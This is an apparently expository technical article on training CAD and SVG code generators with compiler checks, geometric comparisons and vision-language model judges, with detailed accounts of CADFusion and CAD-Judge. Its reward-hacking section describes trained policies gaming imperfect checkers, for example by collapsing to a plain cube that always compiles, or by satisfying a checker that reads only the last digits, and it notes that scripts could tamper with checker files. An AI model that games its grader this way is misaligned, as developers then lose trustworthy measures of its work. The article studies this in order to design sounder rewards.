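# Compiler-based rewards and vision-language model judges in training generative models

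## Compilers, renderers and learned judges as sources of reward

Some generative models write a program instead of producing a picture or shape directly, and other software turns the program into what the user asked for. A compiler builds the shape of a machine part from a design script, a browser lays out a page from HTML, and a renderer draws an icon from a file of curves. Developers usually train these models in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example programs. In the second, the model writes its own programs, a grader (anything that turns an output into a training signal) scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

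Some graders are checkers, fixed programs that always give the same verdict on the same output. Researchers call a checker's reward a verifiable reward. Other graders are learned judges, which are trained models. For visual output, the judge is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text.

People who favour checkers expect them to need less compute than learned judges and to be harder to exploit. *CAD-Judge* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) criticises VLM judges on both counts. A checker may still fail to reward what people want, since a program can compile and build the wrong part.

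### From a request to a grade

In computer-aided design (CAD), for example, a user might ask for a rectangular plate, 60 by 40 by 5 millimetres, with a 10-millimetre hole through the centre. The model in training, usually called the policy, answers with a program. In some systems, the program is a list of commands that draw lines, arcs and circles to form a flat sketch, then extend the sketch to a given depth. In others, it is a Python script that uses CadQuery, a library for building parts. Either version draws a rectangle, gives it thickness and cuts a circle out of it.

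The compiler runs the program on a geometry kernel, a library for exact solid geometry, and returns a solid or an error. For example, an outline that does not close yields no solid. A validity check tests only whether the output compiled into a usable object, and the invalidity ratio is the share of outputs that did not. The check does not compare the object with the user's request, so if the user asked for a plate with a hole, a plate without one or even a sphere would pass.

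A reference comparison measures how much the compiled solid differs from a known correct one. A common measure is the Chamfer distance. To compute it, software samples points on both shapes, averages the squared distance from each point on one shape to the nearest point on the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and adds the two averages. *Ortho2CAD* (2026), which generates parts from engineering drawings, instead measures overlap by dividing the volume the two solids share by the volume they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. *PR-CAD* (2026) combines a comparison with validity checks. The main term of its reward is e^(−αD), where D is the Chamfer distance and α is a constant. The reward also subtracts 0.2 for a badly formatted output and 0.1 for a program that does not run, and adds a term for length.

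These measures need a reference solid and a request with one right answer. *ReCAD* (2025) used only precise descriptions as text prompts in its reinforcement learning stage, because a loose description can fit several valid shapes. A request for "a bracket for a small shelf" has dozens of good answers, and comparison with a reference would penalize any that didn't resemble the reference bracket.

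The VLM judge comes last in the chain, after a renderer turns the solid into images from chosen viewpoints. It receives the images and the request, and returns a score or a preference. It needs no reference, and it is the only one of these three graders that takes the user's words as input. But it judges the part from images, and a hole that stops a millimetre short of the far face can look right from above. *CADSmith* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a finished part satisfies the prompt, and gives it the code and exact measurements from the kernel, such as volume, outer dimensions and the number of faces, along with a three-view image.

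### How a grade changes the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one labelled better than the other. The grader supplies only this label. For each output y, DPO computes r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π is the probability under the policy being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to that copy. The loss for a pair is −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Reducing the loss makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one, and the pairs that r currently ranks in the wrong order have the most influence.

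A checker that returns pass or fail labels outputs one at a time and does not naturally produce preference pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on outputs individually labelled desirable or undesirable. Training raises the probability of desirable outputs and lowers that of undesirable ones relative to a frozen copy of the model, and it measures both changes against a reference point, the model's average drift from that copy. When n preference pairs were split into 2n labelled examples, KTO matched or exceeded DPO for models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, which helps when most outputs fail.

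Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of rollouts, meaning outputs from the policy during training, for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts compile and a validity check gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25, the two successes get about +1.73 and the six failures about −0.58. Training then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. When all eight get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note this problem in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of imperfect checkers and judges.

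*DeepSeekMath* also distinguishes methods by where their training outputs come from. DPO in its basic form learns from samples of the starting model, while GRPO keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. A policy that is graded on new outputs at every step has many more chances to produce one that the grader wrongly accepts, and to be trained on it.

### Reward hacking and the grader's false positives

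*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the fraction of bad outputs that the grader accepts. The false-negative rate is the fraction of good outputs that it rejects. Reward hacking means raising the grader's score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure.

Formal definitions are stricter and require quality to fall. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, so no useful grader qualifies unless it is perfect. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a more practical definition. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy, and hacking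 has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This matches how people choose graders. They look at ordinary outputs, see that the good ones score well, and start training.

The correlation can break because the score is the only information about correctness that the update uses. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse this for a fixed checker that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. The average reward is the share of outputs accepted, regardless of how many of those are correct. Training therefore reinforces both correct outputs and accepted errors, each in proportion to how often it occurs, so it reinforces errors more strongly as they become more common. Separately, the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones may favour the accepted errors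 even more than the correct outputs, or may hold them back.

Moya and colleagues trained a language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a checker that read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it would satisfy the checker, and the starting model had already seen examples of this shortcut. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, because the checker would have returned the same scores if every accepted answer had been correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers for correctness and fed the results into training, correctness reached 95.2%.

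The damage done by a given rate of reward errors depends heavily on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In another, a checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the final success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. The policy can learn to exploit an error with a reliable trigger if it sometimes produces that trigger at the start of training, but random errors give it no pattern to learn.

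*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) found that a checker with a fixed false-positive rate can do more harm when it accepts the same wrong answer on every prompt. A small model was trained on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer for each. When every multiplication had its own planted answer, the share of rewarded probability on wrong answers fell from 12.8% in the starting model to 2.5%. When all 64 shared the same planted answer, the share was 16.0%, and true accuracy fell from 97.4% to 84.0%. Because all prompts train the same parameters, rewarding a wrong answer on one prompt makes it more likely on all of them, while rejecting it makes it less likely on all of them. The ten runs with a shared answer ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting value, but at three times the learning rate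 all ten rose far above it. When each prompt had separate parameters, it no longer mattered whether the planted answer was shared.

For this reason, a grader's accuracy on a test set is weak evidence of how it will behave in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on outputs from other sources, while training applies the grader only to the current policy's outputs. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for learned graders, strongly predicted how well a grader picks the best of several finished outputs. They were less sufficient for predicting training results, which also depended on whether the grader and policy came from the same model family. DPO and similar methods tie the policy to a frozen copy partly as a precaution against this problem, because the tie keeps the policy near outputs on which the grader was accurate.

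False negatives do less harm of this kind. They slow learning and can steer the policy away from good but unusual answers, but they do not reward bad ones. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against several deliberately degraded checkers and scored every rollout separately with an exact one. One checker that erred towards accepting answers lowered the true reward in every repeat of the run, significantly in most, and a second, built differently, did worse.

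### The argument for checkers

The case for checkers as a defence against reward hacking has four premises:

1. The checker is exact about the property it tests.
2. Wording and appearance cannot sway it.
3. The policy cannot alter it.
4. The property it tests is close to what people want.

If all four premises hold, a policy can raise its score only by producing better outputs. An earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi cite comes close to this conclusion, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That argument addresses only the first three premises.

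A compiler is a reliable judge of whether code compiles because it defines what counts as compiling. Programs that have to interpret free-form answers are less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. The checkers were deterministic but still made errors about equality, mostly by rejecting correct answers. Checkers have their clearest advantage over learned graders in being harder to exploit through surface features. Flattering phrases and attractive lighting don't change a Chamfer distance, but policies have repeatedly exploited learned graders through such features in experiments.

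The third premise depends on what the output can do. A list of sketch commands can only draw, but a CadQuery script is ordinary Python and, unless the developer isolates it, can read and write files, possibly including those that hold the checker or its results. *CADSmith* runs each script in a separate process with a 60-second limit. Gupta and Joshi list such access as one of four places where errors enter training, along with wrong reference answers, faulty answer extraction and defects in the checker.

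The fourth premise is most often in doubt, followed by the third when the output is general-purpose code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to narrowness. It argues that a binary check discards most of what its designer cared about, so verifiable rewards are less robust than people assume from their objectivity. *PhyCAD* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a validity check can miss. It tested models on 3,373 requests for parts with limits on size, weight, stress and bending. Claude Opus 5, prompted directly, produced a valid solid for 73.8% of the requests but met all the requirements for only 7.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a valid solid for 62.4% and met all the requirements for 15.5%, so a validity check alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

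Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a checker that tests more than validity. It compares the part's outer dimensions with the ranges in the request, looks for the required features and then simulates the load. After GRPO with this checker, the model met all requirements for 55.7% of the requests, up from 36.6% after supervised fine-tuning. Its share of valid solids rose less, from 94.3% to 99.1%.

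Reference comparisons come closer to the goal, but they score errors by geometry, which may not match how much those errors matter to a user. If the policy omits the hole in the 60-by-40 plate, the volume overlap with the correct part is still about 0.97, even though the plate is useless to someone who needs to put a bolt through it.

### A thousand outputs and a plain cube

This example compares the three graders using invented numbers. A policy writes 1,000 programs for 1,000 different requests. Of these, 600 compile, and 200 of those match their descriptions. Those 200 are the good outputs, and the other 800 are bad. The validity check accepts every program that compiles. The VLM judge accepts 90% of the good outputs and 10% of the bad ones. The reference comparison accepts 190 good outputs and 10 bad ones.

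| Grader | Good accepted (of 200) | Bad accepted (of 800) | Total accepted | Good share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM judge | 180 | 80 | 260 | 69% |
| Validity check | 200 | 400 | 600 | 33% |
| Reference comparison | 190 | 10 | 200 | 95% |

The judge is right nine times out of ten, but only 69% of the parts it accepts are correct. This is because bad parts outnumber good ones by four to one, and the judge accepts a tenth of the bad ones. These 80 bad parts must all come from the 400 that compile but do not match, because the other bad parts produce no image to judge. The validity check never rejects a good part and tests its property exactly, yet two thirds of the parts it accepts are wrong.

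On these figures, even the validity check looks usable as a reward. Gupta and Joshi's rule is that when errors are random, the training signal is multiplied by one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. This factor is 0.5 for the validity check (1 − 0.5 − 0), 0.8 for the judge and about 0.94 for the reference comparison. All three would move the policy in the right direction, but at different speeds.

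The validity check's errors are far from random, however. Suppose the policy starts writing the same short program, which builds a plain cube, for every request. The program always compiles, so the number of accepted outputs rises from 600 to 1,000, while the number of good parts falls from 200 to roughly the number of requests for a cube. Short, simple programs tend to compile more reliably than long ones, so training can move the policy toward the cube gradually. The cube is also the worst case in the sense of Li and colleagues, a wrong answer that the check accepts for every prompt, so no prompt provides a signal against it. Once every rollout in each group is a cube, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from, and the policy stops changing even though every output passes the check.

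Of the two checkers, only the reference comparison gives a cube a low score. A cube differs greatly from almost every reference solid, so any rollout in the same group that comes closer to the requested part scores better. Under a formula like that of *PR-CAD*, however, the cube still earns a small positive reward for whatever resemblance it has, while a program that fails to run loses 0.1. On difficult requests, a simple shape can therefore still be the safer choice for a weak policy.

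A VLM judge that sees the request would probably reject most of the cubes too. Its 10% error rate doesn't show whether it would, because that rate applies to the bad parts the policy made before training, not the ones it makes after.

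## CADFusion: training on a vision-language model's preferences, and what the labels cost

CADFusion is a text-to-CAD system trained partly on feedback from a VLM judge. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) present it in *Text-to-CAD Generation Through Infusing Visual Feedback in Large Language Models* as the first to feed images of the rendered parts back into training. It trains LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to write lists of sketch and extrusion commands as plain text. Zhou and colleagues designed CAD-Judge to replace this kind of pipeline, so the claim that checkers are cheaper depends largely on what CADFusion's labels cost.

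### From descriptions to preference pairs

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example command lists. Wang and colleagues took these lists from DeepCAD, a public dataset of CAD models, and rendered one image of each part. GPT-4o, a VLM from OpenAI, drafted a description from the image. People then corrected the drafts and could drop parts that were too complicated to describe. This left about 20,000 descriptions, each paired with its command list. The researchers trained the model on 90% of these pairs for 40 epochs (complete passes).

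Five rounds of visual feedback follow, each with the same steps:

1. The policy writes five programs for each of 1,000 descriptions.
2. A renderer draws one image of each part that compiles.
3. LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, receives the description and the image and returns a score from 0 to 10.
4. The pipeline discards invalid and low-quality samples and forms about 1,500 preference pairs from the rest, with the higher-scoring program labelled as better.
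5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs for five epochs. The frozen copy that DPO needs is the model from the latest supervised stage.
6. Supervised fine-tuning runs for one more epoch on the original data.

The prompt instructs the judge to comment as a harsh grader on three points before giving a score: whether the overall shape is correct, whether the number of components is correct (especially circular holes), and whether the components are spread out naturally, without clustering or colliding. It excludes texture, smoothness and colour from the assessment. None of the points concerns exact dimensions, so a plate with a 14-millimetre hole instead of a 10-millimetre one could still get full marks.

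### The case for visual feedback

Supervised fine-tuning can penalise a program that produces the right part, because it compares the policy's output with the reference program token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The plate with a hole, for example, can be made by drawing a rectangle with a circle inside it and extruding the sketch once, or by making a solid plate and then cutting a cylinder from it. If the reference uses the first method, the second counts as an error, although the two parts are identical. Wang and colleagues add that this kind of training favours continuity from one token to the next and may miss how the whole part looks.

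The policy cannot be trained directly to shrink the difference between the rendered image and an image of the correct part. That would require a gradient, a calculation of how a small change in the policy would change the image, and gradients cannot pass through the rendering step. DPO avoids this problem because it requires only a judgment of which of two programs led to the better image.

These are good arguments against relying on imitation alone, but they don't favour a VLM over a checker. A Chamfer distance also gives the same score to two programs for the same solid, and it can rank outputs for DPO without a gradient. CADFusion could have used one, since the descriptions in its dataset belong to existing parts. Only the VLM compares the output with the user's words, which matters when a description is loose.

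### Results

Six people ranked the outputs of four systems for each description, with 1 as the best. CADFusion averaged 1.86, and a version with supervised training alone averaged 2.03. Text2CAD, an earlier model that learned only from command sequences, averaged 2.97, and GPT-4o, with eight examples in its prompt, averaged 3.22. Supervised training therefore accounts for 0.94 of the 1.11-place gap between CADFusion and Text2CAD, and visual feedback for the other 0.17.

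This ranking is the best available evidence that the VLM's labels moved the policy towards what people want, because it doesn't rely on a model's judgments. But it covers only about 50 samples, so the difference of 0.17 places could easily be partly due to chance.

Text2CAD scored better on geometry, with a Chamfer distance of 30.23 against 45.67 for CADFusion. But the test favoured Text2CAD because the model had expert prompts that specify each sketching step. When Text2CAD received CADFusion's shorter descriptions, its Chamfer distance rose to 235.91.

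For the other comparisons, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to score one image of each part out of 10. They chose a different VLM from the training judge to avoid rewarding the policy for matching that judge's preferences. The scores seem to exclude programs that failed to render, because GPT-4o's own programs averaged 5.13 even though 74.26% of them failed. If failures had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded 2.57, even if every valid program had scored 10. The last column of this table gives each score multiplied by the share of valid outputs, which counts failures as zero.

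| Training | GPT-4o score | Invalid outputs | Score with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 7.69 | 4.84% | 7.32 |
| Visual feedback, no further supervised training | 5.94 | 88.87% | 0.66 |
| Visual feedback with a likelihood term in the loss | 6.21 | 3.46% | 6.00 |
| One alternating round, VLM labels | 8.76 | 4.42% | 8.37 |
| One alternating round, human labels | 8.28 | 17.03% | 6.87 |
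| Three alternating rounds, VLM labels | 8.89 | 4.21% | 8.52 |
| Five alternating rounds, VLM labels | 8.96 | 6.20% | 8.40 |

### Why most outputs stopped compiling

Visual feedback without further supervised training raised the share of invalid outputs from 4.84% to 88.87%. The evidence doesn't establish that this was reward hacking. A program that fails to compile produces no image, so the judge never gave one a high score, and the policy was not rewarded for writing them. GPT-4o's score for the parts that did render also fell, from 7.69 to 5.94.

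A more likely explanation is that the labels carried no information about validity. The pipeline had filtered out the invalid samples, so both programs in every pair compiled. DPO's loss depends only on how the probability of the better program has changed relative to that of the worse one. The loss can therefore fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse one loses more. The loss doesn't control where that probability goes, and it can go to invalid programs, since most possible strings of commands are invalid.

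The third row of the table fits this account. Wang and colleagues added a negative log-likelihood term to DPO, which directly rewards the model for giving high probability to example outputs, and only 3.46% of outputs were invalid. The GPT-4o score was still lower than after supervised training alone, so keeping the programs valid was not enough to make the visual feedback useful. Only alternating with supervised training raised the score. Wang and colleagues attribute the need for alternation to forgetting, because too much of either kind of training at a stretch erodes what the model learned from the other.

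The pipeline already had the missing information, because it had to compile every program before rendering it. Any program that failed to compile could have been used as the rejected program in a preference pair, without extra grading.

### Labels from a model and labels from people

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the VLM's scores with human ones for a single round. The version with VLM labels scored 8.76, compared with 8.28 for the version with human labels. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of getting consistent scores from a group of annotators.

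The version trained on LLaVA-OneVision's labels may also have scored higher because GPT-4o gave the scores, and the two models may share preferences that people don't have. Both worked from one image per part, and GPT-4o had also drafted the descriptions against which it later scored the parts. Only human judges could settle this, and the human ranking did not include the version trained on human labels. The invalidity ratio does not depend on any model's preferences, and it was also worse with human labels, at 17.03% against 4.42%. But if preference labels carry no information about validity, that difference is weak evidence of which labels reflected shape more accurately.

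Using a single view also limits what the judge can detect. Wang and colleagues used one image because the VLMs of the time performed much worse with several. That image may not show that a part lacks a boss on its underside. GPT-4o's evaluation had the same limitation, so it could not show whether training had made such errors more common.

Human correction of the descriptions improved the supervised model. When Wang and colleagues trained it on GPT-4o's uncorrected drafts instead, its score fell from 7.69 to 6.56. Expanding the uncorrected set to about 170,000 examples raised the score only to 6.60. Replacing the VLM judge with a checker doesn't save this labour, because the system still needs good descriptions.

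### The cost of CADFusion's labels

Each of the five rounds of visual feedback uses 5,000 programs, for a total of 25,000. All of them go through the compiler, and those that compile also need an image and a VLM score. The 25,000 programs yield about 7,500 preference pairs, or one for every 3.3 programs. Wang and colleagues report that the five rounds took about 2.5 days on four A6000 graphics processors (GPUs). That is about 240 GPU-hours, a total that does not separate labelling from training.

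Most of the benefit came from the first round. The last four rounds required grading another 20,000 programs but, with failures counted as zero, raised the score only from 8.37 to 8.40. Without that correction, the score rose by 0.20 over the same rounds.

People could have done the grading at this scale. If a person needs 15 seconds to score an image, 25,000 images take about 104 hours. Wang and colleagues preferred the VLM because annotators are expensive and hard to keep consistent, and collecting new labels every round would multiply both problems.

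### Scaling to online training

DPO can reuse preference pairs, and CADFusion goes through each set of pairs five times. GRPO needs new rollouts at every step, so it needs far more grades. *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that used 64 rollouts for each of 32 images per step. This comes to 2,048 rollouts a step and 1,024,000 over 500 steps, about 41 times as many as CADFusion. At 15 seconds each, a person would need nearly 4,300 hours to grade them.

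That run compared each drawing with an input image. In a second run, Rodriguez and colleagues trained a policy to write Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG), a text format for drawings, from captions alone, with a 7-billion-parameter VLM as the judge. This second run used 16 × 32 × 1,000 = 512,000 rollouts. The last column below divides total GPU time by the number of outputs, so it includes the time spent writing outputs and updating the policy as well as grading.

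| Run | Grader | Outputs | Hardware and time | GPU-seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADFusion, five rounds | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 25,000 | 4 A6000s, 2.5 days | 35 |
| Image to SVG | Comparison with the input image | 1,024,000 | 32 H100s, 3 days | 8.1 |
| Text to SVG | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 512,000 | 8 A100s, 4 days | 5.4 |

The runs used different GPUs, policies and tasks, so the table can't isolate how much compute each grade took. CADFusion's figure also includes five more epochs of supervised training. But a learned judge was practical in the text-to-SVG run, where a small VLM graded half a million outputs on a single eight-GPU machine within four days, including all the other work in the run.

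A rough calculation suggests that the judge's calls account for only a small share of the computing time. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,000 tokens of image and text performs about 14 trillion operations. On a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second, that takes about 0.14 seconds. A million such calls use about 40 GPU-hours, less than 2% of the 2,304 that the image-to-SVG run used. Writing the drawings takes much longer. When Rodriguez and colleagues evaluated their trained 7-billion-parameter model, it needed 63 seconds per drawing.

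The estimate is for a judge that reads one image and answers in one word. CADFusion's judge also writes comments before its score, and a model generates text one token at a time, which uses a GPU less efficiently. If the comments made each call take ten times as much GPU time, a million calls would take about 400 GPU-hours, or 17% of the image-to-SVG run.

A VLM can also act as a judge without generating any text. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) ask a VLM a yes/no question about an image and calculate the reward as σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no), where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the model's raw scores for the two answers before it picks one, and σ is the logistic function. A single pass over the image and question gives a score between 0 and 1. They use this score to search for good images at generation time, not to train a policy, but the search can still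 exploit loopholes in the question. They found that the question needs enough detail to prevent this.

Making a judge harder to exploit can multiply the number of calls. If a developer uses three judges, gives each one four views of the part, and asks three separate questions about every view, each output needs 36 calls. At 0.14 seconds per call, grading a million outputs takes about 1,400 GPU-hours, or 61% of the GPU time for the entire image-to-SVG run. If the judges also wrote comments, which take ten times as much compute, grading would use about six times as much GPU time as the run. If the developer instead paid a provider an assumed $0.001 per call, grading a million outputs would cost $1,000 with one call each and $36,000 with 36. CADFusion's 25,000 single calls would cost $25 at that price.

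Developers can recover part of this by reusing verdicts and grading several outputs at once. In one experiment in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-VL-235B, a 235-billion-parameter VLM, to judge during training whether answers about charts matched the image. They stored every verdict, so an identical answer about the same image needed no second call, and ran up to eight calls at a time. They aimed to keep training about as fast as with a keyword-matching program. Stored verdicts probably help less in CAD, where programs are long and two rollouts can differ by a single coordinate.

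### What a checker costs

Zhou and colleagues argue that rendering CAD models is slow and VLM review is expensive, and that a local compiler avoids both problems. The August 2025 version of their paper gives no timings or prices to support this. The pipeline they criticize is also more expensive than CADFusion's, because it renders several views and calls remote VLMs. CADFusion renders one view, and its judge is an open model that a developer can run locally.

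A reference comparison also requires more than compiling the program. CAD-Judge builds a solid from the commands and converts it to a boundary representation, which describes the solid by its faces and edges. It then approximates the surface with a mesh of small flat pieces, samples points evenly from the mesh, and computes the Chamfer distance. A developer can prepare the reference part's points the same way once and store them.

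Computing the Chamfer distance between two clouds of 2,000 points takes roughly 30 million operations to measure all 4 million pairs, several hundred thousand times fewer than the VLM call estimated above. Building the solid may take much longer, but grading with a VLM also requires the solid, and usually a mesh, before rendering. Switching to a checker therefore saves only the rendering and the VLM call. If building the solid takes a second and each call takes 0.14 seconds, switching hardly changes the total grading time when the judge makes one call, but removes most of it when the judge makes 36.

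Slow programs can delay either kind of grader. The image-to-SVG run averaged about 520 seconds per step. If a step that long had to wait for a CAD script that hung for 60 seconds, the limit used in *CADSmith*, it would take about 12% longer unless the GPUs had other work to do meanwhile.

Making the references is often the largest overlooked part of the work in a reference comparison. CADFusion took existing references from DeepCAD, but for a new kind of part someone has to design a correct example for every training request. The text-to-SVG run used about 16,000 captions with no matching SVG files, so a reference comparison could not have graded its outputs.

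Some checkers also depend on output that a large model generated before training. The keyword program that Yao and colleagues used for safety questions called no VLM during training, but it matched answers against a list of the objects, people and actions in each image. Qwen3.5-397B had generated these lists for 1,555 images. This takes far fewer model calls than one per rollout, because the number of calls grows with the number of images rather than the length of training. But any mistake in a list stays in the reward for the whole run.

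## CAD-Judge: replacing the judge with a compiler and a geometric comparison

Like CADFusion, CAD-Judge uses supervised training followed by training on graded outputs, but a program does the grading instead of a VLM. Zhou and colleagues call this program the Compiler-as-a-Judge Module. The name is slightly misleading, because the program checks that an output is valid and then also compares it with a reference. Every training prompt therefore needs a known correct CAD model. CAD-Judge uses the compiler alone only at test time, when there is no reference.

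### From a program to a label

Zhou and colleagues started with about 137,000 parts from DeepCAD, paired with text descriptions from the Text2CAD dataset. They fine-tuned a language model on 90% of these, then had it write programs for the descriptions in the validation set, another 5% (about 6,850 parts). The model had not trained on these descriptions, so its mistakes on them should resemble the ones it would make for a user.

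The grader compiles each output and its reference program, samples points from both solids, and computes the Chamfer distance between the two sets of points. It labels the output good if the distance is below a threshold, and bad if the distance is above it or any earlier step fails.

With P̂ for the points on the predicted part and P for those on the reference, the Chamfer distance is

CD(P̂, P) = (1/|P̂|) Σ_{p̂ ∈ P̂} min_{p ∈ P} ‖p̂ − p‖² + (1/|P|) Σ_{p ∈ P} min_{p̂ ∈ P̂} ‖p − p̂‖²

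where |P| is the number of points in P. The first term is large if the predicted part has material where the reference has none nearby, and the second is large if the predicted part lacks something.

Suppose the policy makes the 60-by-40-by-5-millimetre plate 6 millimetres thick. If the bottom faces line up, the top faces are 1 millimetre apart. The top face makes up about 40% of each plate's surface, so each of the two terms is about 0.4 and the distance is about 0.8 square millimetres. Zhou and colleagues normalise the parts and multiply the distances by 1,000. If normalising means scaling the longest side to 1, the thick plate scores about 0.2. A distance of 50 on this scale means typical gaps of about 16% of the part's longest side.

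The paper does not state the threshold, but the labels depend on it. The thick plate would be a good example at a threshold of 1 and a bad one at 0.1. The paper's text makes clear that the bad examples are the policy's own outputs, but its notation puts the reference program in their place. Taken literally, this would train the policy away from correct answers.

### Learning from single labels

A threshold labels each output separately, so CAD-Judge trains with KTO instead of DPO. For a prompt x and an output y, KTO computes

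r(x, y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The reference point z₀, the policy's overall drift from the frozen copy π_ref, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. Each output then has a value:

v(x, y) = λ_D σ(β(r(x, y) − z₀)) if y is desirable

v(x, y) = λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r(x, y))) if y is undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function, β controls how quickly the value levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two kinds of example. The loss that Ethayarajh and colleagues define is

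L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

where E is the average over the training data and λ_y is whichever weight applies to y. They include λ_y only to keep the loss from becoming negative, so minimising L is the same as maximising the average value.

Zhou and colleagues print the loss as L = E[v(x, y)], which has the wrong sign. For a good output with β = 0.1, both weights at 1 and z₀ at 0, the value rises from 0.50 to 0.73 if training raises r from 0 to 10. The original loss falls from 0.50 to 0.27, but the printed loss rises with the value, so minimising it would make good outputs less likely. The printed formula works only if it is maximised, which is probably what they meant, since they describe the method as maximising utility.

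Ethayarajh and colleagues' simplest method for using KTO with numerical scores includes a threshold, but they also suggest giving more weight to examples with extreme scores. CAD-Judge describes no such weighting, so a part that barely misses the threshold counts as much as one that looks nothing like the reference or fails to compile.

### The compiler at test time

A user's request comes without a reference solid, so CAD-Judge can't compute the distance. Instead, it uses its Compiler-as-a-Review Module to check whether the program compiles. If compilation fails, perhaps because an outline doesn't close or the command list has no end marker, the system adds the error to the prompt and the model writes a new program. The default is one retry.

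| Retries allowed | Invalid outputs | Mean Chamfer distance × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.62% | 53.11 |
| 1 | 1.54% | 52.55 |
| 2 | 1.45% | 51.71 |
| 3 | 1.38% | 51.72 |

The first retry fixes about 41% of the failures, and the second fixes only 6% of those that remain. If every attempt had the same 2.62% chance of failing, a single retry would leave fewer than 0.1% of outputs invalid. The failures must therefore cluster on certain descriptions, which the model still fails on even with the error message in the prompt. The mean distance barely changes because a valid but wrong shape, such as a plain cube, passes this check on the first attempt and is not retried.

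This use of the compiler carries little risk of reward hacking. It does not update the policy, so the policy cannot learn to exploit the compiler, and it checks only a few outputs per request.

### Pairs and single labels compared

To test the labelling method, Zhou and colleagues trained the policy on pairs ranked by GPT-4o, on pairs ranked by Chamfer distance, and on CAD-Judge's own good and bad labels, which come from the threshold. GPT-4o ranked the outputs in each pair by how well their rendered images matched the prompt. The last row of the table below is identical to their default system, which retries once at test time, so the fairest baseline is the model with one retry and no preference training. They report that baseline in a separate experiment.

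| Training after the supervised stage | Mean distance × 1,000 | Median distance × 1,000 | Invalid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.12 | 0.74 | 2.52% |
| Pairs ranked by GPT-4o | 122.87 | 18.52 | 6.02% |
| Pairs ranked by Chamfer distance | 69.58 | 2.29 | 2.76% |
| Good/bad labels from Chamfer distance | 52.55 | 0.62 | 1.54% |

If the settings match across the two experiments, both kinds of pairwise training made results worse. GPT-4o's pairs more than doubled the mean distance, and even pairs based on the distance itself raised it by about 26%. Only the good/bad labels improved on the baseline, by less than 5%. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the harm from pairwise training than of what the policy learned from the checker.

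Both the source and the form of the labels mattered. Switching from GPT-4o to the Chamfer distance while keeping pairs lowered the mean by 53.29. Then switching from pairs to good/bad labels while keeping the Chamfer distance lowered it by another 17.03. Zhou and colleagues attribute the second improvement partly to "reduced cognitive load", which might apply to human annotators but not to a program that compares two numbers.

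A better explanation may be that comparing two parts always makes one the preferred example and the other the rejected one. If the policy writes two wrong parts for one description, the less wrong one is preferred, while a threshold would label both bad. If both parts are correct, their distances still differ slightly because the sampled points are random, so one correct part is rejected.

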